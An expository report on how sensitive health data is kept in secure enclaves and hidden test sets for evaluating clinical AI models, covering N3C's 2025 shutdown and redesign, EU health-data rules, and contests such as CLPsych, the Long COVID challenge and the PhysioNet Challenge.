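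A researcher first writes a program that defines the patients and the measurements to extract. OpenSAFELY's tools then generate dummy data, made-up values in the same format, and the researcher tests the program on it using an ordinary computer. When the program runs without errors, the researcher submits it through a website, and OpenSAFELY runs it on the real records inside the companies' data centres. The researcher can't open the patient-level files and can view only summary tables and figures. Before any of these leave the secure environment, trained checkers look for small counts and other details that could identify individuals. OpenSAFELY also keeps a public log of every program that researchers run.

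The first large study linked the records of more than 17 million adults to about 11,000 COVID-related deaths, showing that the method could work at scale. It appeared in *Nature* in July 2020, within months of the start of the pandemic.

The design has a drawback for testing AI that the N3C team does not face. Dummy data have the right columns but none of the oddities of real records. The MIMIC user who found the mixed-up blood-cell counts could look at the values, while an OpenSAFELY user would have to think of such an error in advance and write a program to check for it. A team whose model fails can ask only for more summaries. OpenSAFELY also requires researchers to publish their code, which suits epidemiologists but would put off a company that wants to keep its model secret.

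### What European law will require

Regulation (EU) 2025/327 on the European Health Data Space makes enclaves the general rule for research on health records in the European Union. It entered into force on 26 March 2025. Its rules on research use apply to most kinds of health data from 26 March 2029, and to some others, including genetic data, from 26 March 2031.

Under these rules, a researcher or company applies to a public "health data access body" for a permit, for purposes that include training, testing and evaluating algorithms and AI systems. The body has three months to decide on a complete application and can extend this by another three, so a permit could take far longer than the usual two weeks at N3C. The body provides anonymised data, or coded data without names if the applicant shows that anonymised data would not be enough.

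Permit holders may work on the data only in a "secure processing environment", the regulation's term for a data enclave. Its operator must:

- admit only the people named in the permit, each with a personal login, and show them only the data the permit covers;
- use up-to-date measures against unauthorised reading, copying or removal;
- keep logs of who did what for at least a year;
- undergo regular audits.

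The access body must check every requested download and may release only non-personal data. The European Commission must set the detailed technical requirements by 26 March 2027.

A European hospital can still share data by other lawful routes, but a permit will not let anyone download patient-level records as PhysioNet's users do. Scores should pass the check easily, but trained models will be harder to clear, because a model may itself count as personal data if someone could recover facts about a patient from it. N3C's old practice of letting researchers export models on their own assurance would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

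### The shutdown of September 2025

Researchers can use an enclave only while someone keeps it running. N3C ran on Foundry, a commercial platform made by the data company Palantir. According to an HHS contract notice, the department awarded Palantir the NCATS contract for the platform without competition, and the contract took effect on 28 September 2023. N3C went offline on 27 September 2025, one day short of two years later.

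NCATS's *N3C Community Forum* (2026), the slides from a meeting with users that January, gives the sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 September 2025 | N3C goes offline |
| 1 October to 12 November | The federal government shuts down |
| 1 to 12 December | N3C reopens temporarily |
| 10 December | HHS provides a way forward for the platform |
| 12 January 2026 | The platform comes back online for staff to rebuild it |

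N3C reopened to users on 2 March 2026, according to Case Western Reserve University's *N3C Platform has Officially Reopened* (2026). Researchers had been locked out for just over five months, apart from the twelve days in December.

NCATS has given two explanations for the shutdown. At the January meeting, it called the shutdown "sudden and unexpected" and attributed it to a department-wide order to consolidate platforms, saying N3C was one of the first programmes affected. The April version of NCATS's *N3C Getting Restarted Guide* (2026) attributes it to an HHS effort to consolidate pricing for platform technology, and says N3C paused while the parties negotiated contract payment terms.

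The accounts are compatible, since a department that starts to buy a platform centrally would also renegotiate what each programme pays. The timing fits the April account because the contract was about to turn two years old, but NCATS has not confirmed that the contract had run out. In both accounts, NCATS says nothing was wrong with N3C itself. A purchasing dispute was therefore enough to stop more than a thousand approved research projects.

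NCATS also reports that no data left N3C during the pause, and that the government made exceptions during its shutdown so that staff could keep protecting the records. So the outage harmed researchers but not patients' privacy.

### What users lost and had to rebuild

Staff used the pause to back up more than 60 terabytes of data and over 100,000 pieces of code, covering 1,022 of 1,034 projects. Users who had not fetched their code during the December opening could ask for it. The rest of a returning user's work survived unevenly:

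| Before the shutdown | After the reopening |
|---|---|
| An approved project | The lead researcher submits a new request, which takes three to four working days, and team members rejoin |
| Code Workbooks, the tool in which many researchers wrote their analyses | Gone, so the code needs adapting to other tools |
| Shared templates that many analyses started from | Gone, with a replacement planned |
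| Tables that a team had derived from the data | The team has to generate them again |
| Records of export requests and planned publications | Missing from late 2024 onwards |
| Over 190 past releases of the data | Only releases 192 and 197 are available |
| New COVID-19 records from hospitals | None since October 2025 |

The January slides listed the old releases among what N3C had lost. In the April guide, NCATS instead described them as "archived". Users' access was removed to keep the platform sustainable, but N3C retains the releases to preserve the integrity of past research. NCATS could therefore in principle restore one if someone challenged a published result, but until it does, a researcher who wants to rerun an old analysis still can't access the release it used.

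This undoes much of the benefit of numbered releases. A team that followed the advice to tie its analysis to a release in October 2022 can no longer reproduce its own scores, and neither can anyone else. The team can run the same program on release 197, but if the score changes, nobody can tell whether the data or a mistake in the original work caused it.

If PhysioNet shut down, MIMIC's users would still have the files on their own computers. An enclave's operator controls all access to the data, so an interruption there affects every user, and a benchmark kept in an enclave lasts only as long as the operator's contracts.

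### The rebuilt N3C

NCATS used the pause to bring forward a redesign, partly to avoid a repeat. In the old N3C, hospitals' raw records arrived on the same platform on which researchers analysed them. The new design splits the work among separate operators, as NCATS's *National Clinical Cohort Collaborative (N3C) Community Forum* (2026) laid out in July:

- The Regenstrief Institute, a health research organisation in Indianapolis, matches records that belong to the same person across different sources, such as hospital records and insurance claims. It works from coded identifiers and never has access to the records themselves.
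- Axle Informatics, a contractor, receives the hospitals' records and converts them into the common format.
- Palantir runs the environment in which researchers work, which holds only processed data.

If NCATS has another dispute with Palantir, it should be able to move the analysis to another platform without touching the raw records. Storing those records separately also addresses hospitals' concerns about who can see the data they send. NCATS's *N3C Community Forum* (April 2026) names three people who oversee the raw storage, none of whom can open the files.

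Until now, every project at a given level could use the same large tables. Under the redesign, each project will also have its own workspace, containing only the records of the patients it needs. The professor's request will have to define these patients precisely enough for a computer to identify them, for example as adults who were admitted to hospital with COVID-19 and later discharged. The system will then assemble their records. The professor will have access for one year and can renew it twice.

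NCATS is also testing three options that give hospitals more say. A hospital can leave decisions to the NIH committee, rule out certain kinds of use in advance, or review each request itself. A hospital that reviews requests has 30 days to object, and if it doesn't respond, that counts as approval.

Other rules have become stricter. Only a permanent employee with a rank at least equivalent to tenure-track professor may submit a request, and a university official must approve it. The postdoc may join a project but can't lead one. Patient-level data still may not leave the enclave, and under the July slides only "reviewed aggregate outputs" may. If NCATS applies that wording strictly, it will end the exemption for trained models.

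Project-specific workspaces protect patients better, but they make it harder to compare AI systems. If two teams define their patients slightly differently, or if a hospital objects to only one of the projects, the teams will test their models on different people. Johnson, Pollard and Mark ran into the same difficulty with studies on MIMIC, but here the steward's design would cause it. Teams can avoid it by reusing the same patient definition, which N3C encourages, or by working under a single approved request.

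Most of this was still a plan in late 2026. In April, N3C was taking in no new data and was testing possible systems on synthetic records. The July schedule put the new workspaces in the winter of 2026 and in 2027. It listed five signed transfer agreements for the transition, compared with 96 under the original scheme, and every hospital that wants to contribute again has to sign a new one. N3C's budget rose by $4 million for 2026, so money was not the obstacle.

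At the reopening, NCATS gave existing members priority and put off admitting new users until the redesign was complete. In practice, N3C has since been a frozen collection of COVID-19 records for people who already had access. This may be changing. According to NCATS's *N3C Community Forum*, a meeting on 30 October covered ORBIT, a new system for registering users and managing their access, and a challenge that will use N3C data. The draft code of conduct that NCATS put out for comment in July also explicitly covers algorithm validation and prize contests.

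### NIH's rules for sensitive data since 2025

N3C is one of many collections that NIH classes as controlled-access repositories. According to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), institutions in six countries, including China and Russia, have had no access to any of these repositories since 4 April 2025. PhysioNet began to block the same six countries three months later. Researchers in other countries outside the US remain eligible for N3C's de-identified data.

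NIH has also limited the use of generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other content, with controlled-access genomic data. Its notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) reminds researchers that they may not give these data, or anything derived from them, to public AI tools. It also bans them from sharing generative models trained on the data, including the models' parameters. N3C holds no genomic data, so the notice does not apply to its records, but N3C's own ban on taking data out also prohibits pasting a patient's history into a public chatbot.

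The genomic rule on sharing models is stricter than PhysioNet's, which allows sharing under the original agreement. The NIH ban prevents models from leaking someone's genome, but it also prevents other groups from testing them. The researchers can publish only their code and scores, so anyone who doubts the scores has to obtain the data and train a new model. NIH seems to recognise this problem. In May 2025 it asked, in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), how researchers could prevent leaks while still sharing their tools. That December, NIH (2025) proposed a common policy for protecting research participants' data and took comments until March 2026.

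Security rules have also become stricter. According to the University of Delaware's *Important Update to NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025), anyone who stores controlled-access genomic data has had to meet the federal standard NIST SP 800-171 since 25 January 2025. The standard has 110 requirements. Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) announced on 21 October that the university had to pause access to NIH's main genomic database and other controlled-access repositories until its systems complied.

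An enclave should spare universities most of that work, because the data never reach their computers and the operator has to meet the standards only once for everyone. This did not help Wake Forest's researchers in October 2025, because N3C was also offline.

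## Two prediction contests held inside data enclaves

Most enclave users work on their own questions at their own pace. A shared task is harder to host because many teams arrive at once, bring their own software and work towards the same deadline. Organisers held one in NORC's enclave in 2021, using tweets from people who had attempted suicide, and another in N3C in 2022, using the records of COVID-19 patients.

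### Donated tweets and a chain of agreements

The 2021 contest was part of CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology. Teams had to predict from people's tweets who had gone on to attempt suicide. One subtask used tweets from the 30 days before the attempt, and the other used tweets from the six months before it. MacAvaney and colleagues, who organised the contest, believe it was the first to give a whole research community access to sensitive mental-health data inside an enclave.

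The tweets came from OurDataHelps, a website where the company Qntfy collects data for research. Survivors of suicide attempts donated their own posts, relatives donated the posts of people who had died, and others contributed because they wanted to help. Donors also filled in a questionnaire about their gender, date of birth and the dates of any attempts. The contest could therefore score systems against reported attempts, whereas most earlier work had used proxies such as a move to Reddit's SuicideWatch forum.

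Using real outcomes left a small sample. The collection included 3,631 people, of whom 1,613 had attempted suicide. Only 250 of those had donated tweets, answered the questions on gender and age, and given a date for the attempt. Of the 250, 68 had tweeted in the 30 days before the attempt and 97 in the six months before.

The organisers paired each of these people with a control, a donor of the same gender and similar age who had not attempted suicide and had tweeted about as often. They took the control's tweets from the same period, so that a system could not tell the groups apart by what was in the news. They set aside about 15% of the people as the test set, 22 for the 30-day subtask and 30 for the six-month one. Half the people in each test set had attempted suicide.

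Qntfy signed one agreement with NORC, and NORC signed a data use agreement (DUA) with each team. The University of Maryland's ethics board approved a single protocol for the research and the sharing. The teams could also use a second collection, of Reddit posts about suicide, without the ethics approval it normally requires from their own universities, because according to the CLPsych contest page they could reach it only inside the enclave.

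### Working without the internet

Team members logged in to a remote Windows-style desktop and from there connected to a cluster of rented Amazon computers, which ran the team's programs. Neither the desktop nor the cluster had internet access. Users could not print, take screenshots, or copy and paste between the enclave and their own machines.

NORC's staff reviewed everything that went in or out, checking exports for disclosures and imports for viruses and code that might allow unauthorised access to the data. To shorten the queue for review, the organisers loaded the data, more than 4,000 software packages and a simple baseline system that teams could build on in advance. Teams could also debug outside the enclave on a practice set of public tweets, where the task was to identify people who had used a depression hashtag.

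Inside the enclave, each team received a training file and a test file. The test file left out the dates of attempts. Teams could read the test tweets. Each team submitted a file with a label and a risk score for each person.

NORC admitted 21 teams. Five handed in results by the deadline, with three entries each for both subtasks.

### What the scores say

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines two things: how many of the people who had attempted suicide a system found, and how many of the people it flagged had really done so. With hits, false alarms and misses as counts,

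F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

The baseline was a standard statistical formula based on counts of single words and pairs of words. The table below compares it with the best entry in each subtask and with a rule of flagging everyone, which nobody entered. The counts are calculated from the rates that MacAvaney and colleagues published.

| Subtask | System | Attempts found | Controls flagged by mistake | F1 |
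|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Baseline | 7 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 0.636 |
| 30 days | Best entry (team UlyaLamia) | 9 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 0.692 |
| 30 days | Flag everyone | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 0.667 |
| Six months | Baseline | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 0.710 |
| Six months | Best entry (team ScyLab) | 11 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0.815 |
| Six months | Flag everyone | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.667 |

On the 30-day subtask, the winning entry found two more attempts than the baseline but raised two more false alarms, so both classified 14 of the 22 people correctly. *Determining a Person's Suicide Risk by Voting on the Short-Term History* (Bayram and Benhiba, 2021) describes the winning method, which classified each tweet separately and combined the results by vote. The entry was the only one of 15 to beat the baseline's F1, and it narrowly beat the rule of flagging everyone.

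The paper's conclusion gives a higher F1, of up to 0.823, but the results table lists 0.823 as an F2 score, which penalises a missed attempt more than a false alarm. The team NUSIDS got that score on the six-month subtask with an entry whose F1 was 0.703, slightly below the baseline's. The entry found 13 of 14 attempts and flagged 10 of 14 controls, though one person from each group seems to be missing from its scores. Flagging everyone would have given an F2 of 0.833.

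### How little 30 people can settle

ScyLab's result on the six-month subtask looks like a clear win. Both it and the baseline found 11 of the 15 attempts and missed 4, but ScyLab raised 1 false alarm where the baseline raised 5:

- baseline: 22 / (22 + 5 + 4) = 22/31 = 0.710
- ScyLab: 22 / (22 + 1 + 4) = 22/27 = 0.815

The whole difference rests on four people. One more false alarm would have cut ScyLab's score to 0.786.

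The share of attempts found is uncertain as well. Eleven of 15 is 73%, but another 15 people might have given a different figure. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a proportion p measured on n people, gives

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 11 out of 15, the interval runs from 48% to 89%, so the test cannot distinguish a system that misses half of all attempts from one that misses one in nine. To narrow the interval to about five points either way, the organisers would have needed about 300 people with attempts in the test set alone, more than the 250 they had left after filtering.

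The gap in false alarms could also be luck. Both systems judged the same 15 controls, so only the controls on whom they disagreed can show which was better. In the case most favourable to ScyLab, its one false alarm was also among the baseline's five. The systems then disagreed on four controls, and ScyLab was right about all four. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and four tosses would all land the same way 12.5% of the time. If ScyLab's false alarm was a different person, ScyLab was right in five of six disagreements, and a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance 22% of the time. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%.

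ScyLab's test score may also overstate how well its method works. *Using Psychologically-Informed Priors for Suicide Prediction in the CLPsych 2021 Shared Task* (Gamoran, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team first tested the method on the 164 people in the training set, repeatedly training on four-fifths of them and scoring the rest. The average F1 was 0.710, compared with 0.815 on the test set, and the method wrongly flagged 17.5% of controls, compared with 6.7%. The training result is probably the better guide because it comes from more people, but it may also be too high, since the team chose its 30 measurements by looking for differences between the two groups. The team had worse luck on the 30-day subtask, where its equivalent model scored 0.589 in training and 0.421 on the test.

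Even an exact measurement would not apply to ordinary users, because half the people in the test had attempted suicide. If 1 in 200 users attempted suicide over some period, a system with ScyLab's test rates, run on 20,000 users, would correctly flag 73 of the 100 who did and wrongly flag about 1,330 others, or roughly 18 false alarms for every correct warning. Gamoran and colleagues discuss this trade-off and argue that there is good reason to avoid false alarms in early screening, because people at risk can be suggestible.

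### What happened when a team scored itself again

The team SoS had the lowest official score on the 30-day subtask. Its simplest method classified each person by the three most similar people in the training data. It identified 3 of the 11 people who had attempted suicide and wrongly flagged 7 controls, for an F1 of 0.286. In *Learning Models for Suicide Prediction from Social Media Posts*, Wang, Badal and colleagues (2021) describe a second round of tests. Models that had done worse on the training data had done better on the test data, so the team concluded that it had overfitted. It retrained its models, holding back a fifth of the people in the training data to choose between them, and scored seven models on the same 22 test people. The method that had scored 0.286 now scored 0.741, better than the official winner.

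The fix was sensible, but the team had found the fault by studying its test results, so it was no longer testing on unseen data. The paper reports both rounds, but its abstract gives only the 0.741. A reader comparing abstracts would rank the last-place team above the winner. An enclave controls what leaves it, but a team can look at the test set again without taking anything out. Preventing that takes a separate rule, such as having the operator keep the answers and limit the number of attempts.

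### Why 21 teams shrank to five

MacAvaney and colleagues do not say why each of the 16 other teams dropped out, but they asked all the teams what had gone wrong. Most of the complaints arose because the enclave's routine procedures did not suit the contest's tight schedule. NORC opened accounts the same way it does for government agencies, so teams waited longer than they expected between signing the paperwork and starting work. Once in, they all requested their code and software at the same time, and each request had to wait for human review. Teams that tried to avoid the wait had to retype their code because they could not paste it in.

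Support staff worked in a single American time zone, which slowed down teams on other continents. Many researchers like interactive notebooks, where they can run code a few lines at a time, but the enclave did not offer these on its more powerful machines. Unplanned outages were also more disruptive near a deadline. Still, several teams were grateful to work with data they could not otherwise have seen, and some praised the free computing time.

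The organisers recommended more lead time and questioned whether a short contest was the right format. They pointed to MIMIC, which researchers have used together for years without a common deadline, and proposed admitting teams to the enclave gradually. In the meantime, they gave all 21 teams several more months of access.

### A second attempt in 2022

CLPsych held another contest the next year, in which teams used Reddit posts to find changes in a person's mood and rate the person's suicide risk. The organizers followed the earlier advice by asking applicants in advance which software they needed, making notebooks available on the cluster and setting up a chat channel where teams could help each other (Tsakalidis, Chim and colleagues, 2022, *Overview of the CLPsych 2022 Shared Task*).

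The enclave's running costs limited the organizers to 15 teams, so they chose among 37 applications and merged some small teams. Teams still found that some files their software needed were missing. For example, a common program for splitting text into words tries to download a 13-megabyte file on first use, which is impossible without internet access.

About a week before the deadline, a technical fault outside NORC's control stopped several teams from running their code. The organisers then offered every team a copy of the data to use outside the enclave under the DUA they had already signed, so the contest ran on credentialed access for its last few days. This was easier to defend for Reddit posts than it would have been for donated tweets, but people whose data is in an enclave have to trust that organisers will keep it there even when a deadline is at risk.

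Only three of the nine teams that entered the main task submitted from inside the enclave. The best of those had an average F1 of 0.598 across the three kinds of post, compared with 0.649 for the best team outside. The organisers listed the two groups separately because teams inside had fewer resources. Half of the 18 participants who answered a survey said they had faced many difficulties in the enclave but would have finished there if the fault had not occurred. The organisers now recommended giving teams a two-week trial with part of the data, allowing a longer period for final tests, and funding lasting partnerships between enclaves and research groups.

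*Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (Shelat, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came third among 53 teams in a recent contest on social media posts. Systems had to rate suicide risk on a four-level scale, mark the passages that supported the rating and identify 24 clinical risk and protective factors.

### Long COVID: the same idea with thousands of cases

NIH ran its Long COVID Computational Challenge in N3C from August to December 2022. Teams had to estimate how likely each patient who had tested positive for the virus was to develop long COVID, meaning symptoms that persist or appear weeks after infection. They could use each patient's record up to four weeks after the first positive test. A patient counted as a case if a doctor later entered U09.9, the diagnosis code for a post-COVID condition.

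The winning teams shared up to $500,000, with $200,000 for first place. Of the 74 teams that registered, 35 submitted a model, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago Team Wins the NIH Long COVID Computational Challenge*. That is 47%, compared with 24% in the 2021 CLPsych contest. The prize may explain part of the difference. The Long COVID teams also had almost four months and worked with tables of coded records, which need less specialised software than free text.

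In the contest described in *Crowd-sourced machine learning prediction of long COVID* (Bergquist, Loomba and colleagues, 2024), teams trained on 9,031 cases and 46,226 controls, chosen so that both groups had had similar numbers of medical visits before infection. A hidden test set held another 2,257 cases and 11,557 controls.

An NIH working group organised the contest, and the non-profit Sage Bionetworks set it up inside N3C. Together they kept the test patients out of sight altogether:

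1. Each team joined one existing data use request, so all of them worked on the same selection of patients.
2. The team wrote its programs in N3C. In place of the test set it found placeholder records in the same format, according to NIH's *Long COVID Computational Challenge (L3C) Webinar* (2022).
3. By the deadline, the team put its finished workflow into a folder called "submission".
4. The organisers replaced the placeholder with the real test patients, ran the workflows and calculated the scores.
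5. They then trained the models again on a larger collection that included newly arrived records, and scored them on patients from two health systems they had left out of that training.

Teams could no longer adjust a model after seeing its score, as SoS had done. The last step, retraining on new patients, was possible only because the organisers had working code rather than files of predictions like those in the CLPsych contest.

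### Results, and who won

Models earned points for ranking patients correctly, on the scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The ten models with the best average over the two tests went to a panel of federal employees, who scored them from 0 to 10 for clinical usefulness and reproducibility. The panel's scores alone decided the final order. These are five of the ten:

| Team | Hidden patients, same health systems | Patients from two left-out health systems | Panel's score | Final place |
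|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convalesco (University of Chicago) | 87.9 | 91.1 | 8.29 | 1 |
| GAIL (Geisinger) | 88.9 | 80.5 | 7.52 | 2 |
| UC Berkeley | 86.4 | 85.9 | 7.39 | 3 |
| Penn | 88.9 | 84.1 | 5.37 | 8 |
| Anonymous Group 4 | 90.5 | 83.6 | 4.80 | 9 |

The model that scored best on the ordinary hidden test finished ninth in the contest. It lost seven points on the two left-out health systems, while Convalesco was the only team in the top ten to improve there. Convalesco's model was also small. It used 131 measurements per patient, compared with 6,000 for the largest model in the contest, and came with a chart that showed doctors which events had raised a patient's risk.

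With so many patients, sampling error is small. The 95% interval is 87.3 to 88.4 for Convalesco's 87.9 and 90.0 to 91.0 for Group 4's 90.5, so the hidden test is large enough to distinguish the two models. Both CLPsych systems found 73% of cases, with an interval of 48% to 89%. If a model had found the same share of the 2,257 cases here, the interval would be about 71% to 75%.

These intervals don't account for the choice of health systems, though. With only two systems, GAIL's fall of eight points might have been a small gain at two others. The patients were not all new either, because the organisers built the second test by pooling the newer records with those from the first round and dividing them again by health system. Teams may therefore have seen some of these patients while designing their models.

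### A large test of a doubtful label

Bergquist and colleagues found flaws that a larger sample would not fix. Many models used the coded identity of the patient's health system as a predictor. This raised their scores because some systems recorded U09.9 far more readily than others, but the identity is not information about a patient's biology and would be useless at a new hospital. A few models relied on entries from the first four weeks, such as "post-viral syndrome" or a visit to a Long COVID clinic, for patients who probably already had the condition the model was supposed to predict. The organisers could spot these shortcuts because they had the models' code and the list of measurements. Ranking the models by score alone would have favoured those that used them.

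The label was unreliable. American doctors could not use U09.9 before October 2021, and not all of them adopted it afterwards, so some controls surely had Long COVID without the code. In the de-identified data, N3C had shifted every patient's dates, so teams could not tell who had fallen ill before the code existed.

After the contest, the organisers retrained Convalesco's model on N3C's limited data set, which has real dates. They kept only patients infected after 1 October 2021, at health systems where at least 1% of patients had a Long COVID diagnosis. The retrained model scored 94.0 on patients from the largest remaining health system, and a version with only 36 measurements scored 93.8. Part of the improvement may come from the cleaner label and part from the extra data, but the comparison does not separate the two. The original model scored 88.0 when the organisers tested it against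 the World Health Organization's stricter definition, which requires symptoms three months after infection.

### The time it took to get in

N3C had been running for two years by then, but getting access still took up much of the contest. In its webinar, NIH allowed a month for a team that filed its paperwork on 21 September to get into the enclave, and another month to learn its tools. That left 24 days before the planned deadline of 15 December, which the organisers later extended by three days. The request to use the data took about a week, but the agreements between NIH and the team's university could take several weeks. Each university on a mixed team needed its own agreement, and NIH's *Long COVID Computational Challenge (L3C) Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) advised independent researchers to find an institution that could sign for them.

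Prize winners had to publish their code, and six of the models are open to anyone. In the shutdown, N3C's users lost access to the 2022 data releases, which held the patient records used to test the models. An outside researcher with access to N3C could adapt Convalesco's published code and use it to train a model on a current release, but could not check the scores of 87.9 and 91.1.

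## Evaluation-as-a-Service: submitting software to data the developer never sees

In the Long COVID contest, the organisers ran the teams' programs on hidden patient data, but every team first had to get access to N3C and write its programs there. With Evaluation-as-a-Service (EaaS), developers don't need that access because they work on their own computers.

### What goes wrong when organisers send out test data

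In the usual shared task, the organiser sends every team the test inputs without the answers. Each team runs its system on its own computers and sends back a file of predictions, which the organiser scores. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Hanbury, Müller and colleagues, 2015) calls this the "Data-to-Algorithms" approach and describes its faults.

One problem is that teams have the inputs before the contest ends. In the readmission contest, a team could ask a doctor to read the test notes and guess the outcomes, or notice that these notes come from different wards than the training notes and adjust its system to fit them.

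The organiser also ends up with predictions but no programs. If the hospital finds a mistake in its list of readmissions, it can score the old predictions again. But it can't test the winning system on next year's patients, or check that the predictions came from the system the team described.

With sensitive data, the approach often fails because the steward won't send anything out. Hanbury and colleagues note that the law generally permits hospitals to share anonymised records. But large collections can only be anonymised by software, which data owners usually don't trust. The attacks by Morris, Jiang and their colleagues suggest that this distrust is reasonable. Search companies became equally cautious after AOL caused a scandal in 2006 by releasing its users' search logs.

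Some datasets are too large to send, and others go out of date. A company that recommends news articles, for example, learns little from a test on last year's clicks.

### Where EaaS came from

EaaS grew out of information retrieval, the study of search engines. Researchers in this field have compared systems on shared collections of documents since the 1960s, when a group at the Cranfield College of Aeronautics in England first tried the method. Regular contests such as TREC, CLEF and NTCIR followed.

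By the 2010s, organisers could not share much of the data that researchers most wanted, such as tweets, web searches and medical scans. *Evaluation-as-a-Service for the Computational Sciences* (Hopfgartner, Hanbury and colleagues, 2018) cites a warning that academics' share of the work at the field's leading conference was already shrinking as a result. They were falling behind people who had their own data and could test on live users.

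Several groups had been trying out solutions separately, and in 2015 they met at a workshop to compare them. Hanbury and colleagues described the discussion in a white paper, and the 2018 article is the journal version. In both, EaaS includes submitting software and querying the organiser's data through a programming interface.

### Three early forms

The TREC Microblog contest, which began in 2011, asked teams to find the most relevant tweets for a query as of a given moment. Twitter's terms prohibited passing tweets on, so for the first two years the organisers sent out only the tweets' identification numbers and a program that downloaded each tweet from Twitter. Every team had to rebuild the whole collection itself. In 2013 the organisers gathered the tweets centrally and had teams search them through an interface.

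Nobody had to move the data any more, and teams now shared the same search software, which made their results easier to reproduce. But teams could not try new ways of indexing tweets, because the organisers had already built the index. An interface like this also offers little privacy, since developers can read whatever the search returns. It is therefore better suited to data restricted by licensing than to confidential data such as hospital notes.

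VISCERAL, an EU-funded series of contests on three-dimensional medical scans, gave each team a virtual machine (a simulated computer) in the cloud where the scans were stored. Teams installed their software there and developed it on the training scans. For the test, the organisers locked each team out, connected its machine to separate storage that held the test scans, and ran the software themselves.

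Because the organisers had working programs, they could also use them to label more scans. Radiologists had outlined organs by hand in one set, which VISCERAL called the Gold Corpus. The organisers then worked with the teams to run the programs on unlabelled scans and merge the outputs into a larger Silver Corpus. These labels are less reliable than a radiologist's but cost far less, and a contest that collects only predictions could not have produced them.

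NewsREEL, a contest within CLEF, tested systems on live traffic from plista, a German company that recommends articles on news websites. When a reader opened an article on a participating site, plista passed the request to a research team's program, which suggested what to read next. Readers' clicks determined the score, so the contest measured what plista cared about. The company also received job applications that mentioned the contest.

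However, a live test cannot be repeated, because the readers and the news have changed by the next day. It also exposes real people to untested software. A poor news recommendation wastes a few seconds of a reader's time, but a hospital could not let ten unproven readmission models influence care to find out which was best.

BioASQ, a series of contests on biomedical literature, avoided that risk with a different kind of live test. Curators at the National Library of Medicine assign subject terms to new research articles. BioASQ sent systems the articles before the curators reached them, then scored the systems against the curators' choices. The inputs were public, but no team could look up the answers because they did not exist yet. The library entered its own software as a baseline, borrowed ideas from the other teams and improved the accuracy of its suggestions by 4.5%. A hospital could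 copy this design by having models predict which patients discharged today will be readmitted within 30 days, hiding the predictions from anyone who treats those patients, and scoring the models once the 30 days have passed.

### One submission, step by step, in TIRA

TIRA, a platform developed at the Bauhaus-Universität Weimar in Germany, lets organisers collect software in place of predictions. It began with virtual machines and now uses containers. If the hospital ran its readmission contest on TIRA, one team's submission would go like this:

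1. The team packs its program and trained model into a container. The program has to read notes from one folder and write a risk score for each patient to another.
2. The team runs the container on a small public sample, such as twenty invented notes in the same format as the real ones. It can see everything that happens, so it can fix crashes and formatting mistakes.
3. The team uploads the container. TIRA starts it with no network connection, which prevents the program from sending notes to its developers.
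4. The program runs on the 10,000 hidden notes. A second program, which the organiser wrote, compares its risk scores with the actual readmissions.
5. A person on the organiser's side inspects the output and any error messages, because a program could copy a note into either one. An innocent program might do so as well, for example by printing the sentence that made it crash.
6. The organiser releases the score to the team.

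Without a network connection, a container also can't download anything missing from it. The text-splitting program that tried to download a file in the CLPsych enclave would fail here too, although the team would normally discover this at the second step if its own test also ran offline. As in an enclave, the software can't use hosted language models.

The organiser keeps the container, so the organiser can run last year's winning system on this year's notes. Hopfgartner and colleagues envision one standard package that would work for every contest, and a platform that would destroy each virtual machine after its run so that no trace of the data remained. Hospitals have since run similar procedures on their own servers, including in the DREAM challenges.

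### The PhysioNet Challenge: a medical contest with hidden hospitals

The annual George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge is the longest-running medical example. In 2025, teams had to detect Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, from electrocardiograms. According to *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (2025), the organisers assembled 378,624 recordings from six sources and divided them into a public training set and hidden validation and test sets. The test set came from three sources, and the PhysioNet Challenge (2025) ranked teams by their average score across the three, so a system could not win by doing very well on one source and badly on the other two.

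In the 2026 PhysioNet Challenge, models had to use recordings from one night in a sleep laboratory to predict whether a patient would be diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment, Alzheimer's disease or dementia one to six years later. The recordings came from American hospitals and tracked brain activity, heartbeat, breathing and movement (PhysioNet Challenge, *Screening for Cognitive Impairment During Sleep Studies*, 2026).

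The organisers divided the data by hospital:

| Set | Source | What teams received |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Three hospital sites, 6,600 recordings | Everything, including diagnoses |
| Validation | A fourth site | A score for each entry |
| Test | A fifth site | One score, after the contest |

The training data come from the Human Sleep Project, an existing research collection, so they carry conditions similar to MIMIC's. The licence requires training in research ethics and publication of code. When a participant asked which certificate was necessary, the organisers answered that participants could interpret the rule themselves and that missing paperwork should not keep anyone out (PhysioNet Challenge, 2026). The contest therefore combines a fairly relaxed download for training with EaaS for testing.

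Here, withholding the data protected the test more than the patients' privacy. The Human Sleep Project makes its de-identified recordings available to researchers, and the organisers withheld the two hidden hospitals' data only during the contest. Anyone who had downloaded those recordings before the contest could still have had copies.

### What the 2026 rules required

Teams submitted their source code, including the code that trains the model, through GitHub or GitLab. The organisers built each entry in a container, trained it from scratch on the training set, and ran the result on the validation hospital. They aimed to return a score, or an error message if the code failed, within 72 hours.

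Each team could have up to 15 scored entries, five in a trial phase from February to April and ten in the official phase from June to August. Failed attempts did not count. The limit matters because a team can learn a little about the hidden data from each score. Each team then chose a single entry for the test hospital.

The organisers trained the models themselves, so they could check that an entry had learned from the data. They warned teams that they would change the training set, for example by altering the labels or shrinking it to 15% of its size, and train again, which they could not do if they received only trained models. If a model gets almost the same score after training on altered data, its code did not learn from the training set and might, for instance, contain a finished model that its developers built some other way.

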